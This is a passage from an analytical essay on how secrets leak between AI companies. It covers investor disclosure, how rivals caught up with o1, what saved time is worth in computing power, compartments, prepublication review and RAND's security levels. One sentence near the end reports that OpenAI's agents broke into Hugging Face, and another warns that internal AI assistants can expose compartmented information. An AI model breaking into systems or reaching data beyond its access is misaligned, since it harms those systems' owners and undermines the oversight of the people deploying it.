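Competitors can still infer redacted details from what the company discloses. If FrontierOrg discloses a $4 billion order but hides the number of chips, a competitor who knows that such chips cost about $40,000 each can work out that it ordered roughly 100,000. The company could not easily hide the $4 billion too, because its investors need to know about an obligation of that size. Redaction therefore works best for technical terms, such as how the company will connect the chips, and poorly for anything competitors can infer from the total cost.

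### What investors and the public need

The more a company keeps secret from investors, the harder it is for them to judge whether the company is good, because a company with nothing to show has an incentive to call its method a trade secret. In the earlier example, an investor who pays $100 million for a seventh of FrontierOrg gets shares worth only $57 million if the recipe turns out not to exist.

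Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has promised to pay for huge amounts of computing while its customers can leave at any time. Anyone deciding whether to invest in Anthropic needs to know this, even if the figures in the filing also help OpenAI and Google guess how much computing the company will have.

Such documents are useful to the public as well as to investors, because companies rarely describe their risks under legal penalty anywhere else. But companies still choose which risks to emphasize, and securities law requires them to disclose what matters to investors, which is not always what matters to everyone else. Mowshowitz, who takes the danger of an AI catastrophe very seriously, complains that Anthropic mentions this danger only briefly and plays it down to look like a normal company.

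Investors and rival engineers mostly want different information, which limits the conflict between informing investors and keeping secrets. An investor needs to know FrontierOrg's costs, debts and customers, and whether its lead is likely to last, while a rival engineer wants to know the order of the training data. Both want figures that show how efficiently the company trains its models. FrontierOrg could publish its total spending on computing and withhold the cost of each training run, but investors would then have to trust its account of where the savings come from.

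## Whether a hint is enough to copy the work

A hint helps a rival most when the method is quick to explain but slow to discover, and when the rival already has the staff and computers to try it. Many secrets don't meet all these conditions. Rivals often soon discover simple ideas themselves, and complicated ones take more than a conversation to copy. AI companies also tend to catch up with each other within months, which limits how much time a leak can save. The fourth premise, that rivals can use what they hear, is therefore true of only some secrets.

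### What a rival gains from knowing that something works

Suppose a rival learns that FrontierOrg has halved its training costs by changing how it uses its data, but not that the change was to put the hardest data last. The rival then knows that such a change exists but would still have to find it.

This can be enough to change what the rival works on. Say it had thought there was a 20% chance that such a method existed, and an 80% chance that its own team would find the method if it did. The search would cost $10 million and success would save $40 million. The expected saving was only $6.4 million, so the rival had no reason to look. Once it is sure that the method exists, the expected saving rises to $32 million and the search is clearly worthwhile. (These figures are made up.)

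An existence proof also helps after the search has begun. A team that has failed five times would normally wonder whether to stop, but it will probably carry on if it knows someone else has succeeded. It also knows how large a gain is possible, so if its first attempt cuts costs by only 10%, it can tell that it is still missing most of the method.

The rival has to believe the hint, though. An engineer's boast at dinner may be false, whereas anyone can test a product that is on sale. Silence can be a hint too. If FrontierOrg's engineers stopped publishing on data ordering but kept publishing on everything else, a rival could guess why. It would learn much less from the silence of a company that never published anything.

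### What a hint leaves out

The opposing view is that results depend mostly on tacit knowledge, engineering and computing power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described tacit knowledge in biology on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023. He said that someone following a laboratory protocol also has to know why a step failed, for example because the temperature was too low or the mixture needed more of one ingredient, and that some of this knowledge isn't in any textbook.

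A rival that heard FrontierOrg's recipe would still have to decide how to measure difficulty, when to switch to the harder data and what to do if the model got worse at easy tasks. FrontierOrg's engineers have already made the obvious mistakes, but what they know may be split among several of them, in which case none of them could explain all of it even if she wanted to.

But know-how of this kind can also spread through conversation. *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) describes engineers who need specialised knowledge that nobody has published. Working it out themselves can be slow and expensive, so they have a strong incentive to ask other specialists, and the people most likely to know the answer often work for competitors. One talk may convey very little of what a rival needs, but if the rival's engineer can then phone a friend at FrontierOrg each time she gets stuck, the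 two of them could fill many of the gaps.

### What Amodei has said on each side

In the 2023 interview, the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that spies could steal the secret of a nuclear weapon by taking a blueprint. He asked whether the secret of training a model was like that or more tacit. Amodei replied that some of the secrets were "like a one line equation" and others were more complicated.

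His later remarks differ in emphasis. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that many algorithmic secrets are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. That August, on the podcast Cheeky Pint, he put more weight on know-how, saying that simple ideas, such as a small change to the transformer, tend to be discovered independently or become widely known before long. As the field matures, more of a company's advantage comes from things that are hard to build or "a pain to do". This know-how is held by groups of people, which makes it harder to leak.

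These statements are compatible, because a few lines of code could be worth $100 million to a company that trains very large models even if competitors find them within a year. But the emphasis suited each occasion. At the Council, Amodei was asking the government for help against industrial espionage. On Cheeky Pint, he was explaining how an AI company can keep its lead, and a chief executive would naturally like investors to think it can. He named no particular secret either time, so outsiders can't tell how many are of each kind.

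In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei argued that the AI industry needs so much expertise and capital that only three or four large companies are likely to compete in it. But he acknowledged that if AI models learn to build AI models themselves, that ability could spread throughout the economy. A rival would then need fewer skilled people to turn a hint into a working method, and tacit knowledge would protect a secret less well than it does now. There were early signs of this in biology, where Amodei said in 2023 that models could sometimes supply the missing steps in a procedure, although they also made some up.

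### How quickly knowledge spreads between companies

The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms for a 1985 study of how fast technical information reached rivals. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail what the new product or process was and how it worked within about a year. The second period is shorter, presumably because the two start at different points and a rival can take a product apart once it is on sale.

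Mansfield's results suggest that most industrial secrets last a year or so. If FrontierOrg's rivals would have learned the recipe in 12 months, a leak on the first day could save them 12 months at most. But his averages cover many industries, and a company can know how something works and still be unable to make it.

Even published knowledge can take years to reach other companies. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations of scientific papers to measure this delay in the American economy. Between firms, the most common delay was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Citations exaggerate the delay because a firm must finish and write up its own research before it can cite anyone else's. The figures are also a poor guide to AI, where companies release new models every few months. In the 2026 interview, Patel said that very few technologies seem to spread as fast as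 progress in AI algorithms, which he took as a sign that the industry struggles to contain ideas.

### How rivals caught up with o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first well-known reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. Amodei told the Council that this innovation came first from OpenAI. The release gave everyone unusually clear proof that a model did better on mathematics and programming if it reasoned at length before answering.

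DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on January 20, 2025. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that R1 was 130 days behind the closed models at launch. OpenAI had previewed o1 exactly that many days earlier, so o1 was almost certainly the model that R1 had matched. Anthropic announced its "extended thinking" on February 24, 165 days after the preview. Two competitors had produced their own reasoning models within about five and a half months.

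They could have done this in four ways:

- **Independent discovery.** This is easy to believe. Amodei said on Cheeky Pint that a reasoning model is just a language model combined with reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. Google DeepMind had used reinforcement learning years earlier to beat the world champion at Go, so competitors already knew both halves of the idea.
- **Published work.** DeepSeek described its method in a paper that January. Anyone who built a reasoning model afterwards could have read it, so later models say little about leaks.
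- **Copying outputs.** A developer can train one model on the answers of another, which is called distillation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include distillation from reasoning models among the reasons for DeepSeek's success. But a company can distil its own models as well as a competitor's, so this doesn't show that DeepSeek copied o1.
- **A leak from OpenAI.** Nothing in this evidence points to one, and nothing rules it out.

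DeepSeek could have discovered the method independently, helped by knowing that it was possible, which would explain the timing without a leak. But the 130 days are a poor measure of how long it takes to rebuild a method from a hint. DeepSeek may have begun before September, in which case the work took longer than 130 days. It could also have finished some time before it released the model.

The hint was useful to DeepSeek partly because the company was already well equipped. The famously low figure of $5.6 million for its previous model covers only the computing for the final training run, not the earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. According to Amodei, only three to five companies, all American, had been able to produce models at this level before DeepSeek. Very few of the thousands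 of people who could have understood a hint about reasoning models worked somewhere that could use it.

### The gap between open and closed models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, provide a more regular measure of how fast competitors catch up. For each one, Raschka finds the first closed model on public sale to reach the same score and counts the days between them. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier.

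The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4. It then grew by a day every day, and will keep growing until somebody releases a better open model. Other measures give longer gaps:

| Measure | How far open-weight models are behind |
|---|---|
| Raschka, overall score on December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
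| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8–10 months |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index. Barry uses a cybersecurity version of the index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds that the gap was smallest around the time of R1. The gap is longer on private tests, which suggests that open models do better when their developers can see the questions in advance. Three months may therefore underestimate the true gap.

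None of these figures measures leaks, because nobody has worked out how much leaked secrets help open models catch up. Raschka's figures do offer slight evidence that casual talk between American engineers is not the main way to catch up. If it were, an American company should have the advantage, yet the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Amazon may have put less effort into Ergo.

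### How much time a leak saves

The value of a leak to a rival is the time it saves:

time saved = time to independent discovery − time to rebuild from the hint

A leaked hint saves no time if rebuilding the method from it would take longer than discovering the method independently or getting it another way, such as from a published paper.

Suppose a rival would take ten months to find FrontierOrg's recipe by itself. The better the hint, the more time it saves:

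| What the rival hears (made-up case) | Time to rebuild | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierOrg has halved its training costs | 8 months | 2 months |
| The saving came from the order of the data | 6 months | 4 months |
| FrontierOrg puts the hardest data last | 4 months | 6 months |
| The same, from an engineer who joins the rival | 1 month | 9 months |

The same sentence is worth much less to a competitor that is already testing different data orders. If the competitor would have a working recipe in five months anyway, and would need four months to get one working from the leaked sentence, the leak saves one month. A company without enough chips to train a large model saves no time.

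Both kinds of secret that Amodei described can therefore be less valuable to a rival than they look. Leaking a simple idea saves a rival little time, because others would soon discover it anyway. Leaking a difficult piece of engineering saves less time than it might seem to, because the work takes a long time to rebuild even with help. The most damaging leak is of an idea that can be stated in a sentence but that nobody else would think of trying.

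Better AI would shorten both times, as models take over more of the research and engineering. If it halved them, the rival in the table would need five months to discover the recipe, or two months to rebuild it from the full sentence. The leak would save three months instead of six.

The gap between open and closed models sets a rough limit on these savings. If a competitor would match FrontierOrg's newest model in 93 days without help, learning how FrontierOrg built it can save the competitor at most 93 days. The limit is higher for unreleased work. If the secret leaked five months before the model went on sale, the competitor could save up to eight months. Raschka notes that companies may reach a given score with private models well before the public sees it, so leaks about unreleased models are probably the most harmful. A competitor that matched a model's score by spending far more on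 computing would still save money by learning the cheaper method.

### What the saved time is worth

Saved time can be converted into computing power. If the computing needed for a given result halves every *h* months, a company whose methods are *t* months further ahead can do as much as one with this many times the computing power:

2^(*t*/*h*)

With a halving time of eight months, saving six months is equivalent to having about 1.7 times the computing power (2^0.75). A rival with 10,000 chips could do what would otherwise take nearly 17,000. Saving three months is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much.

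The eight-month rate is an estimate for 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that it comes from 231 language models, with a central figure of 8.4 months and a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. It also cites a newer estimate, based on the falling price of reaching a fixed test score. After allowing for cheaper hardware, the estimated improvement from better algorithms in open-weight models is roughly threefold a year.

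*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) used METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI models can complete. It calculated how fast computing power would have had to grow to explain the improvement by itself, then subtracted the actual growth. The remainder, about 3.5-fold a year, is progress in algorithms. Unlike the older estimate, this includes improvements made after the main training run. But the calculation depends on how strongly computing power affects task length, which the paper estimated from only two families of models.

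Amodei told the Council that the cost of a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold.

| Estimate | Yearly improvement | Six months saved is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2023, central figure | 2.7 times | 1.6 times the computing |
| 2012–2023, confidence interval | 1.8–6.3 times | 1.3–2.5 times |
| Price of a fixed score, open-weight models | about 3 times | 1.7 times |
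| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | about 3.5 times | 1.9 times |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2–6 times | 1.4–2.4 times |
| Amodei, March 2025 | about 4 times | 2 times |

The newer estimates are close to the old one, so 1.7 is still a reasonable figure, and perhaps slightly low.

The conversion assumes that the leak moves all of a rival's methods forward by six months, which a single technique would rarely do. FrontierOrg's recipe halves the cost of training. A rival that gets it six months early can train the same models for half the money during those months, but the leak gives it no further advantage after that. If it would otherwise have spent $10 million a month on training, it saves $30 million.

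Progress is also uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that two innovations could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. The first was the transformer, which replaced an older network design called the LSTM, and the second was a 2022 finding about how to divide a computing budget between data and model size. Researchers published both, but a leak of either while it was still secret could have been worth far more than an average six months of progress. The benefit of both grows with the amount of computing used, so the same leak would have helped a company with a huge training budget much more than a small laboratory.

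## Limiting what staff know and what they may publish

A project can tell fewer people its secrets, or it can check what those people publish. Compartments, which restrict a body of information to named people who need it for their work, limit how much one talkative employee can give away. Prepublication review can catch a protected detail in a paper or on a slide, but it can't stop somebody who knows a secret from mentioning it over dinner. The burdens of both controls are easier to document than the leaks they prevent. The fifth premise, that controls can reduce leaks without burdening research too much, is therefore best supported for the least burdensome controls.

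### Compartments in the Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, made compartmentalization his main security rule. Each person was to know only what their job required. He claimed in his memoir that this also made the work more efficient, because people had to "stick to their knitting". Most of the workers who separated uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know they were helping to make a bomb.

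J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought the bomb's designers had to talk more freely, so he held a regular colloquium where the scientific staff heard about problems from across the laboratory. Groves considered this a security risk but allowed it. The laboratory was still isolated from the outside, since it stood on a remote plateau and the army censored the mail.

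The physicist Richard Feynman later described how the stricter rule had slowed work. He supervised young soldiers who did calculations on punched-card machines without being told what the numbers were for. Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them. By Feynman's account, the soldiers then began working at night and inventing better methods. They had solved three problems in the previous nine months and solved nine in the next three, a ninefold increase in speed. Feynman told this story decades later and may have embellished it, and part of the gain came from running several problems through the machines at once. Still, it is plausible that people improve a method faster when they know what it is for.

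Compartments also kept staff from learning about a danger they faced. Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, found that staff at Oak Ridge were storing uranium solutions without knowing that too much in one place could start a chain reaction. The army let Feynman explain the risk only after Los Alamos refused to take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were told.

Soviet intelligence obtained secrets under both systems. Its sources at Los Alamos included Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists who worked on implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium with explosives. The colloquium probably let them report more, but they needed to know about implosion to do their jobs, so Groves's rule would not have kept it from them. At Oak Ridge, Soviet intelligence had George Koval, a soldier whose job measuring radiation took him through many of the buildings. No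 rule based on need could have kept him out of them.

The Manhattan Project's security staff recorded more than 1,500 cases of leaked information, even though the project kept information in compartments. Without the compartments, there might have been more leaks, or the same number but of more sensitive information. This can't be tested, because there was no otherwise identical project without compartments to compare it with.

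### How much a smaller group helps

Compartments reduce the number of people who can leak a secret. If each of *n* people has the same independent chance *q* of letting it slip in a year, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

Suppose the chance is 1% for each person at FrontierOrg who knows the training recipe:

| People who know the recipe | Chance of a leak within a year |
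|---|---|
| 300 | 95% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 30 | 26% |
| 12 | 11% |

These made-up figures overstate how well the compartment protects the recipe. The 12 people who stay inside are the experts on it, so conferences will invite them to speak and competitors will try to hire them. If each has a 5% chance of leaking the recipe, the chance that at least one of them does is 46%.

The compartment also prevents the 288 people outside it from improving the recipe, noticing mistakes in it or avoiding experiments that have already failed. If a leak would cost FrontierOrg $20 million, cutting its probability from 95% to 11% is worth about $17 million a year. The company loses by excluding those people if their contributions would have been worth more than that. It can't estimate either value well, but it is more likely to notice a leak than a missed improvement.

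### How prepublication review works

The details differ between organisations, but a typical review has five steps:

1. The author submits a draft before any outsider sees it.
2. A reviewer compares it with the list of protected details and with what the organisation has already released, because two harmless numbers can reveal a secret together.
3. The reviewer consults the teams whose work the draft touches.
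4. The organisation clears the draft, asks for changes, delays it or refuses permission.
5. The author accepts the decision or appeals, and submits the text again if a journal's referees ask for new material.

American intelligence agencies have for decades reviewed what their staff write before it is published, and former staff must submit their writing too. The government can punish authors who skip the review even if they reveal no secrets. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without permission. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his profits, although the government had not accused him of publishing classified information.

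A federal appeals court said in 1972 that the CIA should respond within 30 days to a manuscript submitted for review. Long manuscripts have often taken far longer. Five former officials sued over the review system in 2019. One of them, Melvin Goodman, had waited about 11 months for the CIA to clear a book. Another, the former Navy investigator Mark Fallon, had waited more than seven months, and reviewers made 113 deletions in his book on the interrogation of prisoners. The former officials complained that the standards were vague and that reviewers removed material that was already public or merely embarrassing to the government. Their suit was dismissed, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2021. These examples come from people who sued, so they don't show how long review of an ordinary article takes.

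The handling of a book by John Bolton, President Trump's former national security adviser, shows how a review can go wrong at the fourth step. In April 2020, after months of changes, the career official in charge concluded that the manuscript no longer contained classified information. The White House then had a political appointee review it again, and he concluded that it still contained a lot of classified information. A reviewer who answers to the person a book criticises has a conflict of interest, as does a company's reviewer reading a paper about the faults of the company's product.

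Even a quick review of papers would be awkward for FrontierOrg because conferences have fixed deadlines. If a review takes 30 days, an author must finish a month earlier than her competitors elsewhere. She may decide to give a talk instead, where she can leave the risky part off the slides and say it aloud. Review therefore works best if it is fast enough that people don't try to avoid it.

### A voluntary review for cryptography

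Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA) did almost all the serious research on codes in the United States. Then university researchers began to publish on the subject. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, but withdrew the order after protests.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, asked for talks, and the American Council on Education set up a group of academics and officials. In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary system in which authors would send the NSA their papers on cryptography. The agency could ask them to change or withhold something, giving its reasons. A committee would advise on disputes, but authors could still publish whatever they liked. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would restrain research.

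Academic cryptography grew quickly during the 1980s, so the arrangement can't have held it back much. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it protected anything, because they cannot see the passages that authors agreed to remove. The arrangement also depended on goodwill. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on encryption by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle. John Gilmore, a programmer who opposed such restrictions, got a copy and posted it on the internet.

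A company cannot use this model to protect secrets its own staff know, because authors who are free to ignore the reviewer will sometimes do so. It might suit work with universities, whose researchers would refuse a veto. FrontierOrg could ask an academic partner to allow it two weeks to comment on each joint paper, though it should expect the partner to reject some of its comments.

### The Corson panel and NSDD-189

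In the early 1980s, the US government worried that American science was helping the Soviet Union build weapons. In August 1982, authors withdrew about 100 papers from an optics conference in San Diego because the Defense Department objected. A National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, was already studying the question and reported that autumn.

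The panel accepted that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology. But it concluded that very little of the damage had come from universities or open scientific communication. It recommended leaving the great majority of university research unrestricted and classifying the few projects that needed it. Between these it saw a small grey area, where the government could ask for limited controls if four conditions all held:

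- the technology was developing fast, and little time passed between basic science and its use
- it had identifiable military uses
- the Soviet Union would gain a significant military benefit soon after obtaining it
- the United States was the only source, or other countries that had it protected it equally well.

The last condition is the most useful one for an AI company because it concerns whether secrecy can still achieve anything. FrontierOrg's recipe would meet a commercial version of the first three, since it is new, plainly useful and quick to apply. But if two competitors are already testing different data orders, the recipe fails the fourth, and FrontierOrg would be restricting its own researchers to protect something its rivals are about to have.

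President Reagan's directive NSDD-189 made a simpler version national policy in 1985. Under the directive, fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should classify any work that national security requires it to control. Researchers can then tell which rule applies, because a project is either classified or open.

The directive defines fundamental research as work whose results people ordinarily publish, and it excludes proprietary research. It therefore covers a university's AI laboratory but does not govern what companies publish. The panel's evidence also doesn't directly support openness at AI companies, because the panel found few losses through university science, and most of the important secrets were never held there.

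### OpenAI's restricted project groups

In 2025 OpenAI was limiting sensitive projects to people it had formally admitted, a practice it called "tenting". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, staff building the o1 reasoning model, known internally as Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who had access. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reports that the company had been tightening security since 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek released R1.

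The tents slowed collaboration at first. An insider quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025) said that "you either had everything or nothing", though OpenAI later let people into the parts they needed. The change was sensible, because all-or-nothing access gives each new member far more to leak than the job requires. OpenAI also restricted what staff said outside. In Entrepreneur's *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI*, a former engineer called the company "a very secretive place" and said he could not tell anyone in detail what he was working on.

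A later account suggests that the limits on what staff could see had large gaps. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from November, draws on five people familiar with the company's practices. They said that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and that anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's density may once have deterred intruders, but an AI agent can now search it. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain model weights or critical details of its models.

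Both accounts could be true. OpenAI may have forbidden people to talk about o1 across the office while leaving parts of other projects readable to anyone with the right login. The rule about talking matters more for leaks by people seeking recognition, since an engineer at a party repeats what she has heard and understood, not what she could have looked up. But engineers also look things up, and AI tools make this easier. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, and charged him with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he also used an AI tool meant for staff to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such assistants can show compartmented information to people with no right to it. A company that builds one has to ensure that it shows each user only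 what that user is allowed to see.

People at OpenAI disagree about how much speed to give up for these controls. Some employees who raised concerns concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". One insider says OpenAI has since moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure. That is a large expense, and the new rules may also slow research. Nobody outside the company has figures on whether leaks fell.

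### Google DeepMind's publication rules

Google DeepMind built its reputation on published research, so stricter publication rules were a bigger change there. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* interviewed seven current and former researchers, and Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of its report. DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

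AI research moves fast enough that a technique can lose most of its value to rivals during a six-month embargo, as it can during a paid notice period of the same length. The author can still publish afterward, but she can lose credit for being first if somebody else publishes the technique before the embargo ends.

The rules may also have suppressed criticism. Former researchers said DeepMind was reluctant to release papers that made its Gemini model look worse than other models. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that it held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A paper on how a rival's model fails may give away none of DeepMind's methods, so the need to protect them doesn't explain well why the company would withhold it. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams'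 ability to contribute to the wider field.

The head of the start-up Iris.ai warned that DeepMind's restrictions would stifle innovation, as The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports. Smaller companies build on research they could not afford to do themselves, so they are well placed to know what they would lose, but they also have a reason to exaggerate it.

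The best available figures on how the publication rules may have hurt DeepMind concern its staff. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers through public information. DeepMind hired about 12 of them for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. It made 49% of all hires from this group across Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki's researchers suggest that the publication rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions.

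The rules probably explain only a small part of this. Current and former staff cited rivals' cash offers, shares in companies about to go public, low morale and the shift from open-ended science to products. The two ratios are more than three years apart, so they don't show whether the decline sped up when the rules changed. A growing company also tends to lose more people because it employs more.

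A quarter of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic, more than to any other company, and Anthropic hired 22 people for each one it lost in 2025. Yet Anthropic told Albergotti in 2024 that it was holding back findings on how to make models more capable. Researchers who mainly wanted freedom to publish would probably not have chosen it. A company can apparently restrict publication and still recruit very well if it offers enough of something else, though it might lose the people who joined for the science.

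### MIRI's silence and China's travel limits

In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, announced that its research would be "nondisclosed by default", so most results would stay internal unless it decided to release them. MIRI had no product to protect, but it feared that some of its ideas could help other people build powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. It also hoped its researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to judge whether each idea was safe to publish.

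In December 2020 MIRI said that the research it had begun under this policy had largely failed, and by early 2024 it had moved its main effort to policy and public communication. The failure reflects on the research more than on the secrecy, since open projects fail too. But the secrecy kept outsiders from pointing out mistakes or learning from what went wrong, and donors had to take the work's value on trust.

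A small group also loses more from default secrecy than a large company does, because its most useful critics mostly work elsewhere, while a company with thousands of researchers has many critics on staff. And secrecy keeps an idea from the group's friends more reliably than from a well-funded competitor, which may reach the same idea independently.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The Chinese authorities were concerned that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that US authorities might detain an executive and use the case in negotiations. *The Information* reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

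Travel limits block the method Xu Yanjun used on Western engineers, which depended on getting the target into a hotel and a lecture hall. They don't prevent leaks through online meetings or visitors to China. They also protect only what DeepSeek has not published, and it publishes a lot. The researchers miss the conversations that people go to conferences for, and some of them may wonder whether they should move abroad permanently while they still can. There is no public evidence on whether leaks declined.

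### RAND's five security levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues arrange controls like these in five levels, each meant to defeat a stronger attacker. A company that adopts one level also adopts everything below it. Only some of the controls bear on what people say and publish:

| Level | Attacker | Controls on talk and publication | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Confidentiality agreements | Minimal |
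| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Sharing only with teams that need it, security training, exit procedures, a safe way to report concerns | Minimal |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Formal compartments, screening of new staff, monitoring of unusual access | Noticeable |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups | Review of papers and social media, travel approval, marked decoy documents, reporting of relationships | Reshapes the organisation |
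| 5 | The strongest states' top priorities | No discussion outside approved areas, no remote work, staff confined to one compartment, possibly housing on site | Severe |

At level 2, staff compartmentalize information only by habit. Managers limit who receives a result or a design document, and anybody who wants to share it more widely has to give a reason. FrontierOrg's engineer, who pasted the whole recipe into a busy Slack channel, would have broken this rule. She could have followed it by typing two sentences instead of pasting the recipe. Training should help the people who leak because they don't know what is secret. Exit procedures include a reminder of what departing staff agreed not to repeat.

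Level 3 formalises the habit by dividing work into compartments. Each compartment has a written description, a list of authorised people and a codeword that reveals nothing about the work. Members sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment, and software enforces the list and logs anything that enters or leaves. FrontierOrg might separate data methods from network design, or current techniques from future plans. An engineer in one compartment could then reveal only part of what a rival needs. The separation also makes some discoveries less likely, because a new way of ordering data may work only with a particular network design.

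The decoys at level 4 are known as canary traps. Suppose FrontierOrg allows 32 people to read the recipe. It picks five unimportant details, such as the exact percentage of training at which the data gets harder, and writes each in two versions. That makes 2⁵, or 32, different copies, one for each reader. If all five details turn up at a competitor, FrontierOrg knows whose copy leaked. If only two turn up, eight people remain suspects.

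Canary traps work much better against stolen documents than against boasting. An engineer who boasts that her team puts the hardest data last has repeated nothing that differs between the copies. The false details can also mislead FrontierOrg's own staff, who may waste a week on an invented setting. The company would learn from a match who talked, but not whether that person wanted money, credit or a second opinion.

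RAND puts publication review at the same level as shielding rooms against radio surveillance, and at a higher level than formal compartments. This order suits a scheme organised by the strength of the attacker, but it suits recognition leaks less well, because amateurs and intelligence services can both read a published paper. A company mainly worried about careless talks could reasonably start with training, a short list of secrets and a quick review of papers, and leave the radio shielding until later. This wouldn't contradict RAND's levels, which are meant to describe what protection requires.

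The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about levels 1 and 2, and about the need for compartments. They disagreed sharply over measures that would greatly reduce productivity, collaboration or goodwill. Most people on both sides accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would have these drawbacks, but they disagreed about whether the benefit to a particular organisation justified them. Neither side had measurements to settle this, because the levels are based on the panel's judgement of which defences would work.

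Such measurements are scarce even in older fields. Camp and Williams, in *Preliminary Results from a Comparative Analysis of Counterintelligence and Insider Threat Mitigation*, write that few cases of theft or sabotage by insiders at nuclear sites are public, which makes it hard to tell which protections work. Facilities may keep incidents quiet to avoid embarrassment, and AI companies have the same reason to. Camp and Williams also repeat an earlier guide's warning not to assume that staff follow security rules. If staff paste a compartment's contents into Slack, the project gets little protection but still has all the drawbacks of secrecy.

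### Keeping secrets from overseers

Each of these controls can also keep information from people who should have it. Compartments limit how many employees could notice that a model is dangerous, and publication review lets a company hold back research that embarrasses it. Travel limits and rules on outside contacts make it harder for a worried researcher to seek independent advice.

The reporting channels at RAND's second level solve only part of this. They protect staff who report security concerns within the organisation, but a manager can still ignore a report. California law does not protect staff who go to a private safety group instead, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Nolan, thinks it probably shouldn't. A good argument for his view is that anybody can found a safety group and a rival could fund one. But without that protection, each company decides what independent researchers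 learn, and the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 shows how badly that can go when the rules for outside contacts are unclear.

Companies have begun to give some outsiders access. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI gave METR and another research group, Redwood Research, six days of access. Critics said METR had needed more time and access. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it would let evaluators such as METR verify its safety practices.

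Compartments could make this easier. FrontierOrg could add two independent evaluators to a project's authorised list and have them sign the same agreement as the staff. They could then publish their conclusions about safety after a review that may remove techniques but not criticism. Somebody other than the project's managers would have to settle disputes about whether a passage reveals a technique or is only criticism. At the 1% risk assumed earlier, adding two people who could leak the recipe would raise a 12-person compartment's yearly chance of a leak from 11% to 13%.

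## Giving credit without disclosure

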